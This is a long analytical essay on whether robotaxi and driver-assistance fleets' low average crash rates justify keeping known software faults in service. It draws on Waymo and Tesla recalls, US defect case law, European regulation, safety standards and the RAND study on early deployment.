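A fair comparison of Waymo and human drivers would divide each group's illegal passes by the number of times its vehicles met a school bus with the stop arm out. The district's system flags vehicles that pass a bus, so its citations do not show how many stopped. Waymo could count its encounters from its driving logs, and researchers could estimate the human rate by watching all the traffic at a sample of bus stops. Neither Waymo nor the district appears to have published such a comparison. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around school buses may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

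### Waymo and flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The mistake was therefore in how the software responded after the water was detected. Nobody was hurt.

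Waymo restricted its operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. The recall covers two generations of Waymo's driving system and goes back to March 2022. The restrictions were an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing a permanent one when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11 in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

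By the end of March, Waymo had driven more than 220 million rider-only miles, and its report mentions no earlier flood incident. That record is weak evidence of how the cars handle floods, because very few of those miles can have been on flooded roads with high speed limits. The San Antonio incident could not have affected Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, because San Antonio is not one of the five areas it covers and nobody was in the car to be injured.

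The restrictions reduce the share of the fleet's miles driven on flooded roads but do not change what a car does once it reaches the water. Their success depends on how well Waymo can predict where roads will flood, but they took effect immediately, which a software repair could not have done.

Austin ISD had asked for a similar restriction, based on time of day, and Waymo turned it down. That restriction would have disrupted service far more, keeping Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. It would also have been more reliable than one that depended on predicting floods, because school bus schedules are known in advance.

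### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and use cameras alone. It also introduced software that was supposed to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day.

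In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine, still with one death, according to NHTSA's 2026 document of the same title. The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA has to complete this analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026).

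In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD warned about the poor visibility only immediately before impact or not at all. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's analysis, the update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

This failure is especially serious in a supervised system because the software did not warn drivers in time that the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

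The investigation was still open on July 2, 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request asks for the miles driven in each mode every month since July 2024. It also asks about crashes in which FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, whereas Tesla's public reports use a five-second window. Tesla must also answer a question about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks is relevant to what the company understood about the limits of using only cameras.

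NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as "relatively common", so this failure is less clearly an edge case than a flooded road. Glare or fog bad enough to blind the cameras may still be uncommon. Either way, nine crashes would be hard to notice in Tesla's average. They would be about 1% of the 830 major collisions over 4.4 billion miles that the company reported in February 2026.

These numbers don't show how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility, because Tesla does not publish how far FSD drives in such conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that all nine crashes happened within those 4.4 billion miles. If 1% of the miles were in poor visibility, the rate of such crashes in those conditions would be about 0.2 per million miles, close to FSD's overall rate for major collisions. If only 0.01% were, the rate would be about 20 per million miles, a hundred times as high.

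The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to underreporting.

### One fault in every car

According to Waymo's recall report, all 3,067 of its vehicles had the school-bus fault. One software release introduced it across the fleet in the same month. Human drivers pass stopped school buses for many separate reasons, such as impatience or inattention, and nothing makes all the drivers in a city start doing it at once.

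A fault can appear suddenly, so an average over several years dilutes it even further. The school-bus fault was present for about two months, or 18 million of Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If it had caused 0.01 crashes per million miles during that time, it would have added less than 0.001 crashes per million miles to the overall rate.

Shared faults also make a clean record less informative, because they cause crashes in clusters. Imagine two fleets that would each average one extra crash a year over the long run. In one fleet, the crashes come from unrelated mistakes by individual cars. The other has a 1% chance each year of receiving an update that causes 100 crashes. The first fleet would have no extra crashes in about 37% of years, and the second in 99%. A regulator comparing their records after a few years would probably conclude that the second fleet was safer, although the expected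 number of crashes is the same.

The advantage of shared software is that one repair reaches every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet within two weeks to address the school-bus problem and restricted it within a day to address the flood problem. Human drivers have to learn individually, although many do. FOX 7 Austin reported that about 98% of drivers who received a school-bus citation in Austin in the first semester did not receive a second.

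Harris contrasts human drivers, who have a low rate of repeat offenses, with Waymo, which repeated the violation 24 times. This is unfair as a comparison of drivers because it treats the whole fleet as one driver, but it is a reasonable criticism of the repair, which should have corrected all the cars at once. If the engineers misjudge the cause of a failure, or if it has more than one, every car keeps the fault.

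### Who is at risk

A crash rate counts every crash in a category equally, no matter who is hurt. Illegally passing a school bus mainly endangers children, who don't benefit from the safer taxi rides. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides when students were traveling to and from school, according to Education Week (2026).

Waymo began its replies about the school-bus fault with an average, though it never argued that the average made the fault acceptable. In January 2026, it told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers, and that their performance around school buses had improved since the update. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, read this as a request to overlook an avoidable danger to children because Waymo is safe in general. That reading is harsh, since the statement also described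 work on the problem, but he is right that the pedestrian figure does not address the complaint. It covers pedestrians of every age in every situation. If Waymo's cars had also injured three children at school buses, its injury crashes with pedestrians would have risen from seven to ten, still 89% below the human benchmark.

NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or about one child for every 800 billion miles that Americans drove. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would take some 4,000 years to drive that far. One such death could be bad luck, but it would put Waymo's rate for this kind of harm far above the human rate. Yet Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to 93%.

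## Do regulators and courts accept a good average as an answer to a defect?

Regulators and courts in the United States generally do not accept a good average as an answer to a defect. Federal law requires a recall for a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk". In 1977 an appeals court found such a risk in Cadillacs that had covered 24 billion miles without a documented injury from the defect. Averages matter more in Europe, where regulators compare automated cars with human drivers when deciding whether to allow the cars on the road. Engineers who follow the main safety standards judge each known hazard separately and use crash statistics afterward to check their work.

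### How many failures make a defect

The Safety Act of 1966 protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident happens. To win a recall case in court, the government must prove that a vehicle has a defect and that the defect creates such a risk. The Act does not specify how many failures or injuries this requires.

The first appeal ruling on the subject was *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. General Motors (GM) had fitted 810,000 wheels of one design to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels failed. GM blamed owners who overloaded their trucks, and argued that only failures within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count. The trial judge had instead ruled that a large number of failures proved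 a defect, whatever the cause.

The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a part is defective if a "significant number" fail in normal operation, which includes any misuse the manufacturer can reasonably expect. "Significant" means only more than trivial, and the court expected that the number would not normally be a large percentage of the parts produced. The government had affidavits from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and its statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503. Even 1,503 is fewer than one wheel in 500, but the court considered the evidence sufficient, so GM could not have defended the wheels by pointing to the low rate of documented failures.

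The court did accept that manufacturers need not build parts that never fail, and it called for a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. It also sent the case back for trial because some owners might have overloaded their trucks more than GM could have foreseen.

### Twenty-four billion miles without a documented injury

*United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1977) involved a closer equivalent of a modern fleet-safety claim. In 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, the pitman arm, a steering part that helps turn the front wheels, could snap and leave the driver without steering. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for those models, about six times as many as for the models of the two years before or after. On appeal, GM accepted that the arm was defective but denied that the defect was dangerous.

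The trial judge had agreed with GM. He noted that the cars had covered about 24 billion miles (88 times Waymo's total) with no documented injury or death from a broken arm. GM's expert, Alan Tetelman, testified that the arms broke only at low speeds. He forecast about 250 more failures in the cars still in use, causing two significant injuries, and put the chance of a death below 1%.

The appeals court reversed the decision because undisputed facts proved an unreasonable risk of accidents. GM had sold an unusually high number of replacement arms, arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers had then lost control. The low injury count therefore did not excuse the defect.

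Judge Leventhal, who had written the 1975 ruling, dissented in part. He would have let GM try to prove at a new trial that the failures were harmless, but he found its existing evidence inadequate. Tetelman had estimated the chance of an accident from about 64 confirmed complaints in GM's files, two of which involved minor accidents. At that ratio, 250 failures would cause about eight accidents, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be as high as 27. GM had also excluded complaints it could not confirm, including about 19 accidents. It did not try to show that the 64 complaints were representative of the thousands of failures suggested by its sales of replacement arms.

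The 24 billion miles had a similar weakness. By the rule of three, that distance without a death would limit deaths from the defect to about 1% of the 2013 death rate for human drivers, but only if somebody would have recorded every such death and traced it to the pitman arm. Leventhal objected that GM was relying on a lack of complaints when it could have asked its dealers and customers what had happened. He added that if the case had come early in the cars' life, the government would not have had to wait to see how many people were hurt.

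A driver, Karen Arbuckle, had lost her steering in a turn at 10 to 15 mph, under less stress than GM's experts thought necessary to break the arm. GM dismissed this as one incident, but Leventhal replied that one real case has special significance when experts disagree about whether something is possible.

### When comparative figures helped a manufacturer

GM won a later case about its X-Cars, a line of compact cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early under braking. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia confirmed that more than a trivial number of failures creates a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer may rebut. The D.C. Circuit upheld GM's win in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988).

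NHTSA (2016) cites the appeal ruling as authority for comparing a vehicle's failure rate with those of similar vehicles. This comparison makes sense for a problem like skidding, because any car can skid and the question is whether one model does so unusually often. An operator of automated cars could use the same kind of evidence if regulators suspected its cars of braking too abruptly. The comparison would be less useful for a fault like the one Waymo's cars had at school buses, which engineers had traced to a specific software error.

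### How NHTSA applies the law to driving software

In the same 2016 bulletin, NHTSA explained how it would apply the Safety Act to automated driving. The agency treats software as vehicle equipment, so a software fault can require a recall just as a broken wheel can. If engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers that a defect exists even if no car has failed. This goes further than the 1975 and 1977 rulings, which concerned parts that had already failed many times. The bulletin is guidance and has no legal force.

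The agency must still show that the defect is a safety risk. It usually looks for a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths, but requires fewer when the hazard is severe. It bases this on another 1977 ruling against GM, about carburetors that could cause engine fires. The D.C. Circuit held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be unreasonable. NHTSA also says that some defects, including those that cause a loss of vehicle control, may count as safety risks regardless of how many injuries are likely.

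A fault can require a recall even if it is too small to affect a fleet's average. GM lost the pitman arm case even though it forecast only two significant injuries over about three years.

Waymo's flood recall is consistent with this approach. Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet after one empty car entered floodwater. It told NHTSA that the danger was loss of vehicle control, and it did not cite its crash record as a reason to do less.

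### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" and agreed to add more alerts and checks on drivers. It said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The report gives no fleet crash rate.

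NHTSA published its reasons the following April in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. They set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. The most serious group was 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, killing 14 people.

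The investigators then asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to measure it, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where they could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It also compared Autopilot's design with those of other manufacturers and found that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use widely.

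NHTSA based its finding of a defect on the pattern of avoidable frontal crashes. The agency said it had not relied on a "simplistic crash rate comparison" with other manufacturers, whose crash reporting was different. It also had reason to distrust an overall crash rate because Tesla didn't know about every crash. Tesla learned about crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device deployed, but airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's cars had not reported to the company.

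This reasoning resembles the 1975 ruling on wheels, which required GM to allow for owners who overloaded their trucks. Tesla likewise had to allow for drivers who stopped paying attention, and a better average crash rate would not have shown that it had done enough about their inattention. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query on Tesla's remedy.

### The Benavides verdict

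In private lawsuits, by contrast, a jury has to decide who was responsible for one person's injuries. In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

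Tesla argued in general that its technology prevents crashes and saves lives, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). Its defense in this case was that the technology had nothing to do with the crash. The jury also heard testimony about Tesla's fleet statistics from Mendel Singer, a statistician who criticized the company's Vehicle Safety Report, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

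In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argued on appeal that excessive punitive damages discourage socially useful innovation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They asked the court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $172 million. The technology's benefits to other people are more relevant to how severely to punish Tesla,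 which is the argument's main concern, than to what caused Benavides's death.

Even an accurate fleet average would not have settled that question, because Autopilot could prevent many crashes and still have a design that contributed to this one. In many US states, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Autopilot's benefits do not justify weaker driver monitoring if better monitoring would have kept those benefits and prevented the crash.

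### Two criteria in European rules

European governments have given averages a larger role because they approve automated cars before the cars enter service. The regulator must then judge the whole system, and comparing it with human driving is an obvious test.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving recommended that governments license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If this overall balance of risk was positive, technically unavoidable risks need not prevent the systems' introduction. But the commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of all utilitarian considerations, and its allowance for unavoidable risk would not cover a known fault that the operator could repair.

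The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires that they pose no unreasonable risk, judged overall against a competent and careful driver. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. At an average speed of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US rate of 1.09 in 2013. To get approval, even a manufacturer that meets the target must analyze individual hazards and show how its system deals with them.

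The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles based on two overall comparisons. The principles must be designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim is close to a positive risk balance. The first is stricter, because many crashes involve drivers who are neither careful nor competent. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in June 2025.

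The Act also requires an automated vehicle to drive legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offense. A fleet with few crashes could fail this requirement by repeatedly passing stopped school buses. British regulators can therefore act on dangerous driving before it injures anyone, even if the fleet's crash rate is low.

### How engineers treat a known hazard

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from a design's limits, divides driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous situations safe enough and to discover as many of the unknown ones as they reasonably can. For a known situation, they:

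1. identify the conditions that trigger the dangerous behavior;
2. estimate how likely harm is and how severe it could be;
3. change the design or restrict its use if the risk is unacceptable;
4. test whether the change works.

The standard also allows engineers to use human crash statistics to set a target for the remaining risk, and road testing to check whether unknown hazards are causing more harm than expected. A company that meets that target still has to evaluate the hazards it knows about.

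Koopman helped write UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. It is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company must identify hazards and either reduce each risk or justify accepting it. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate.

Under UL 4600, the company also monitors whether the claims in its safety case remain true once the cars are in service. For example, it might claim its cars stop for at least 99.99% of school buses with their stop arms out. If the cars fail to stop for five buses in 10,000, the claim is false, even if nobody is hurt and the fleet's crash rate improves. The company then has to correct the fault or revise its argument. Such monitoring can reveal a known edge-case failure much sooner than crash statistics can.

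### Waymo's safety case

Waymo similarly describes its published crash data as "retrospective validation" and says it evaluates readiness through its safety case. A good crash record can support Waymo's confidence in this process, but it does not replace the decision about a specific hazard.

The flood recall shows how a new failure can change the safety case. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, withdrawing its approval for conditions it had previously accepted.

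A safety case can also be wrong. Waymo's pre-release review did not keep the school-bus fault out of the software it released in August 2025. Companies usually write their own safety cases and have a financial interest in approving their products. Crash statistics are a useful check because they can show that a fleet is causing more harm than its engineers predicted.

### The case for giving averages more weight

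American defect law developed around mechanical parts, and it may be too strict for driving software. Leventhal distinguished occasional "lemons", which are part of the ordinary danger of driving, from systematic defects that affect a whole class of cars. A badly made steering arm might be in only one car, but a software error is usually in every car that runs the same version. Almost any repeatable mistake by an automated car could therefore count as systematic.

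Regulators do not act against all human drivers when one makes an error. In Austin, people illegally pass school buses thousands of times a year. A regulator that required an automated fleet to have no identifiable failures would set a standard that no human driver meets. The requirement might also discourage companies from looking for faults, because thorough investigations will find more defects to report.

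The law has ways to avoid this result. The D.C. Circuit's 1975 ruling requires balancing safety against cost, and a 1974 amendment to the Safety Act lets NHTSA exempt defects that are inconsequential to safety. NHTSA says it wants to encourage automated technologies that reduce crashes. An operator could argue that the crashes its fleet prevents should count in the balance. The wheel and pitman arm rulings did not address this argument, because neither part made its vehicle safer than one with a sound replacement.

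The argument would be strongest if the only remedy for a fault was to withdraw a fleet that was preventing many injuries. So far, recalls of automated cars have rarely involved that choice. Tesla's owners could keep using Autopilot after its recall, and Waymo kept operating while it updated its software or restricted where its cars could go. When a company can remove a danger at modest cost and keep the rest of the service running, the crashes that the whole fleet prevents are a poor reason to leave the danger in place.

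## When is it right to keep driving with a failure that is known?

It is right to keep driving with a known failure only when good evidence shows that the harm it can do is limited, and when every remedy would be at least as bad as that harm. A fleet's low average crash rate is a strong reason not to withdraw every car, but it is usually a poor reason to refuse a narrower restriction.

### The case against waiting

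The best-known argument for accepting imperfect cars is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared letting people buy automated cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two imagined futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of driving after only 30 years. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000, so about 520,000 more people die when regulators wait.

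Most of that difference comes from getting very safe cars into wide use sooner. The slightly safer cars of the first few years contribute little. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that level, cars that were 10% safer and did 5% of the driving would save

37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185 lives a year

while cars that were 90% safer and did half the driving would save

37,000 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 16,650 lives a year

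In the model, an early start brings the second figure forward, because people take decades to replace their cars and developers improve the software faster when it drives more miles.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 such futures. The 10% policy saved more lives in "nearly all conditions" in the short term and in every combination they tried in the long term, according to passages from the study quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Waymo cites this study to argue against waiting for perfect technology.

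The 500 futures are based on chosen assumptions and are not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies these assumptions, which include how quickly people adopt self-driving cars, how much extra travel those cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The agreement among the 500 results is useful because it shows that the conclusion holds across the assumptions the researchers chose, but it is weaker than evidence that those assumptions are right.

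### When waiting would be better

In the long term, waiting at best matched early release, and only when the cars improved quickly without being widely used. Kalra and Groves thought such improvement implausible in 2017, but Waymo's record makes it look more plausible. Its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million driverless miles. A company can evidently get well past the 10% mark with a small fleet, at least for injury crashes.

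Waiting would also be better if regulators released cars that they wrongly believed to be 10% safer than human drivers. A fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show that its death rate was 10% below human drivers' rate, according to the formula in RAND's earlier study of test mileage. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

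The third risk is public anger. Kalra said that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse was a co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the study.)

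Even if the study is right about when to introduce automated cars, it gives little support for leaving a known fault unfixed. Much of the benefit of early release comes from what developers learn on the road, and once engineers have found a fault and traced its cause, they don't need the public to keep encountering it.

### Objections to counting only the total

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that automated cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but say this is not enough. To illustrate this, Koopman imagines in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and expects the public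 to reject them.

The example shows that the total isn't the only thing that matters, but it doesn't show how much weight other considerations should have. It is horrifying partly because the deaths have one obvious cause that the operator has left in place. If the only way to prevent the 10,000 deaths were to return to 40,000, the choice would be much harder.

One objection is that good overall crash figures can hide a transfer of risk to people who did not choose it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) applies the ethicist Sven Ove Hansson's questions about risk to automated cars, including how far the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it. Unlike robotaxi passengers, who accept some risk in return for a ride, children at school buses are exposed to risk without getting a ride.

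Waymo's figures show no such transfer between broad groups of road users. Its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all far below the human benchmark. But "pedestrians" is a very broad group, and analysts who divide people finely enough will nearly always find some who face a higher risk, such as children at one kind of bus stop. A fairer test is whether those children face more danger in total, counting all the other streets where the fleet makes them safer.

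Refusing to shift risk from one group to another also causes deaths. Koopman and Widen quote an example from Noah Goodall in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall says this may not be acceptable, and *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point about cyclists. But rejecting those cars would mean 900 more deaths overall, and pedestrians never agreed to the risk from drunk drivers either. The objection to shifting risk is therefore much more persuasive when the operator could avoid the extra risk.

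Koopman and Widen also reject the idea that a good overall safety record can excuse negligence. They write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Courts may consider a driver's good record when choosing a penalty, but not when deciding guilt. Koopman and Widen want negligent driving by computers to be vanishingly rare, and would not let a manufacturer use its fleet's average to excuse any particular instance of it.

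This standard is difficult to apply to a fleet, because the same software drives farther in a day than most people do in a lifetime and will make more mistakes in total. Koopman recognizes that it is complicated to count a fleet's violations as if they belonged to one license holder. But an operator that leaves a known fault in service, however rare, is closer to a driver who knows the brakes are failing and chooses to drive anyway than to one who misjudges a junction by mistake.

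Losing public trust matters even to somebody who counts only lives. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian. It then lost track of them and pulled over, dragging them underneath. Koopman and Widen say the company tried to portray this as a freak event. Cruise suspended its operations after the crash.

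RAND's two futures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths such a reaction could cause. If a 20-year delay leads to 520,000 additional deaths, then a decision that makes the delay one percentage point more likely leads to 5,200 additional deaths in expectation. The real number could be far smaller, since the anger might affect only one company for a few months. Even so, an operator that defends a fault by pointing to the lives its fleet saves should also count the lives it puts at risk by provoking a backlash.

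### How safe people want automated cars to be

Surveys suggest that most people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* reports that people surveyed by Liu and colleagues would accept self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Koopman and Widen describe this level as only tolerable, and report that cars would have to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

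Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied the reasons in three experiments with 4,566 participants and found that people distrust algorithms and overestimate how well they drive. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* explains why this overestimation matters. A car slightly safer than the average driver is attractive only to people who think they are average or worse. If only 2% of drivers thought they were below average, only about 2% would want the car.

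Waymo has about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. That would pass the four-to-five-times test if the test were about injuries, but Waymo has not shown the same reduction for deaths. Its reduction in injury crashes is also far short of a hundredfold.

The surveys asked about overall safety, so they don't show whether people would accept a very safe fleet with a specific fault that its operator knows about. Public acceptance also doesn't settle whether it is right to keep such a fleet on the road. People who overestimate their own driving may reject cars that would save many lives, and they may also tolerate a risk that falls mainly on other people's children.

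### Restricting the cars until a repair works

An operator with a known fault can reduce its operating domain until a repair works, as Waymo did for flooded roads. The restriction has a cost, because the fleet gives up miles on which it would have been safer than human drivers. If Waymo suspends 2 million miles of driving, and average human drivers cover the same distance instead, the cost, at the injury rates given earlier for human drivers and Waymo, is

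2 × (3.77 − 0.67) = 2 × 3.10 = 6.2 injury crashes

The whole fleet drove about that far each week in late 2025. On these figures, the suspension is worthwhile if the fault would have caused more than about six extra injury crashes over those miles. Few faults are that dangerous, so suspending a whole fleet for a rare fault will usually do more harm than good.

A narrow restriction costs far less. Take the imaginary fault from earlier, which affects one mile in 100,000 and causes two crashes a year in a fleet driving 200 million miles. The dangerous situation takes up only 2,000 of those miles, and avoiding just those would give up about 0.006 prevented injury crashes. In practice, the operator can't locate the situation so exactly and has to close more roads than necessary. But if both crashes would injure somebody, it could suspend up to

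2 / 3.10 = 0.645 million miles

before the restriction did more harm than the fault. That is more than 300 times the distance driven in the dangerous situation. An operator therefore doesn't need a precise forecast of where the fault will occur to justify a restriction.

The dispute in Austin was closer. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving for a little over eight hours each school day, which is about a quarter of the week. In late 2025 the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. If Austin had 8% of that, its share of Waymo's total mileage to date, and the driving was spread evenly over the week, the suspension would have removed about 39,000 miles. Waymo's advantage in Austin is 2.73 injury crashes per million miles, so the weekly cost would have been

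0.039 × 2.73 = 0.11 injury crashes

The district was recording about 1.5 illegal passes a week, so the suspension would have prevented more injuries than it caused if at least 7% of those passes would have injured someone. That rate seems high, but 25 passes without a collision are too few to rule it out.

The result changes if only serious injuries and deaths count. Human drivers in Austin have 0.17 such crashes per million miles and Waymo has had none, so each week of suspension would be expected to add only about 0.007 of these crashes. The suspension would then be worthwhile if at least one in about 230 illegal passes would have seriously injured or killed a child. Nobody had enough evidence to say whether the risk was above or below that. The request was reasonable while the fault was active, and it became harder to justify as violations grew rarer after the repair.

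Avoiding only the streets where buses were stopping would have been easier for Waymo to justify. If that had affected a tenth of the miles, the break-even risk would have fallen to one serious injury in about 2,300 passes. Many of the trips could also have taken another route, with almost no loss of safety.

### What this calculation leaves out

The figure of 6.2 assumes that human drivers would replace every suspended Waymo mile. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home instead. About half of Waymo's miles may also be empty, and somebody driving their own car would not need to replace those. If human drivers replaced only half the distance, the cost would be

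2 × (0.5 × 3.77 − 0.67) = 2.4 injury crashes

If human drivers replaced less than about 18% of the service's miles, suspending it would reduce injuries. The human benchmark also matters. With the lower injury rates from the IIHS study, 1.49 for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo, suspending the service would add 2.4 injuries instead of 6.2, even if human drivers replaced every mile.

The calculation also gives all injury crashes equal weight, though most are minor and a car that hits a child crossing the road may kill the child. Counting serious injuries separately helps, but the result then depends on very few crashes. Both versions leave out who is injured, whether the car broke the law, and whether the public will trust the operator afterward.

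Inconvenience to passengers and lost fares are also missing. Passengers' interests deserve consideration, particularly those of people who cannot drive. The operator's lost revenue is a weaker reason to keep driving, and it gives the company an incentive to finish the repair.

### The Ford Pinto

The standard example of a company putting a price on a known defect is the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it and start a fire. In the popular account, Ford worked out that it would be cheaper to let people burn than to repair the cars. The evidence is a Ford memo from 1973, which put the cost of a safety improvement at

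12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

and its benefit at

180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of this account is wrong. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered cars and light trucks across the American market, and Ford had sent it to NHTSA to argue against a proposed regulation. The value of $200,000 for a life came from NHTSA.

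Schwartz also corrected the death toll. Critics had claimed that hundreds of people died in Pinto fires, but the documented number was 27. A better fuel tank would have saved at most that many, because some of the victims might have died anyway. A writer at WardsAuto, a trade publication, still repeated the legend nearly 20 years after Schwartz's article, and published a correction when a Ford manager complained.

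Ford still suffered badly from the case. It recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978, and Indiana prosecuted the company after three teenagers died in a Pinto fire that year. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote that Ford got the trial moved to another town because of hostile publicity. Critics were accusing Ford of rushing to sell a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

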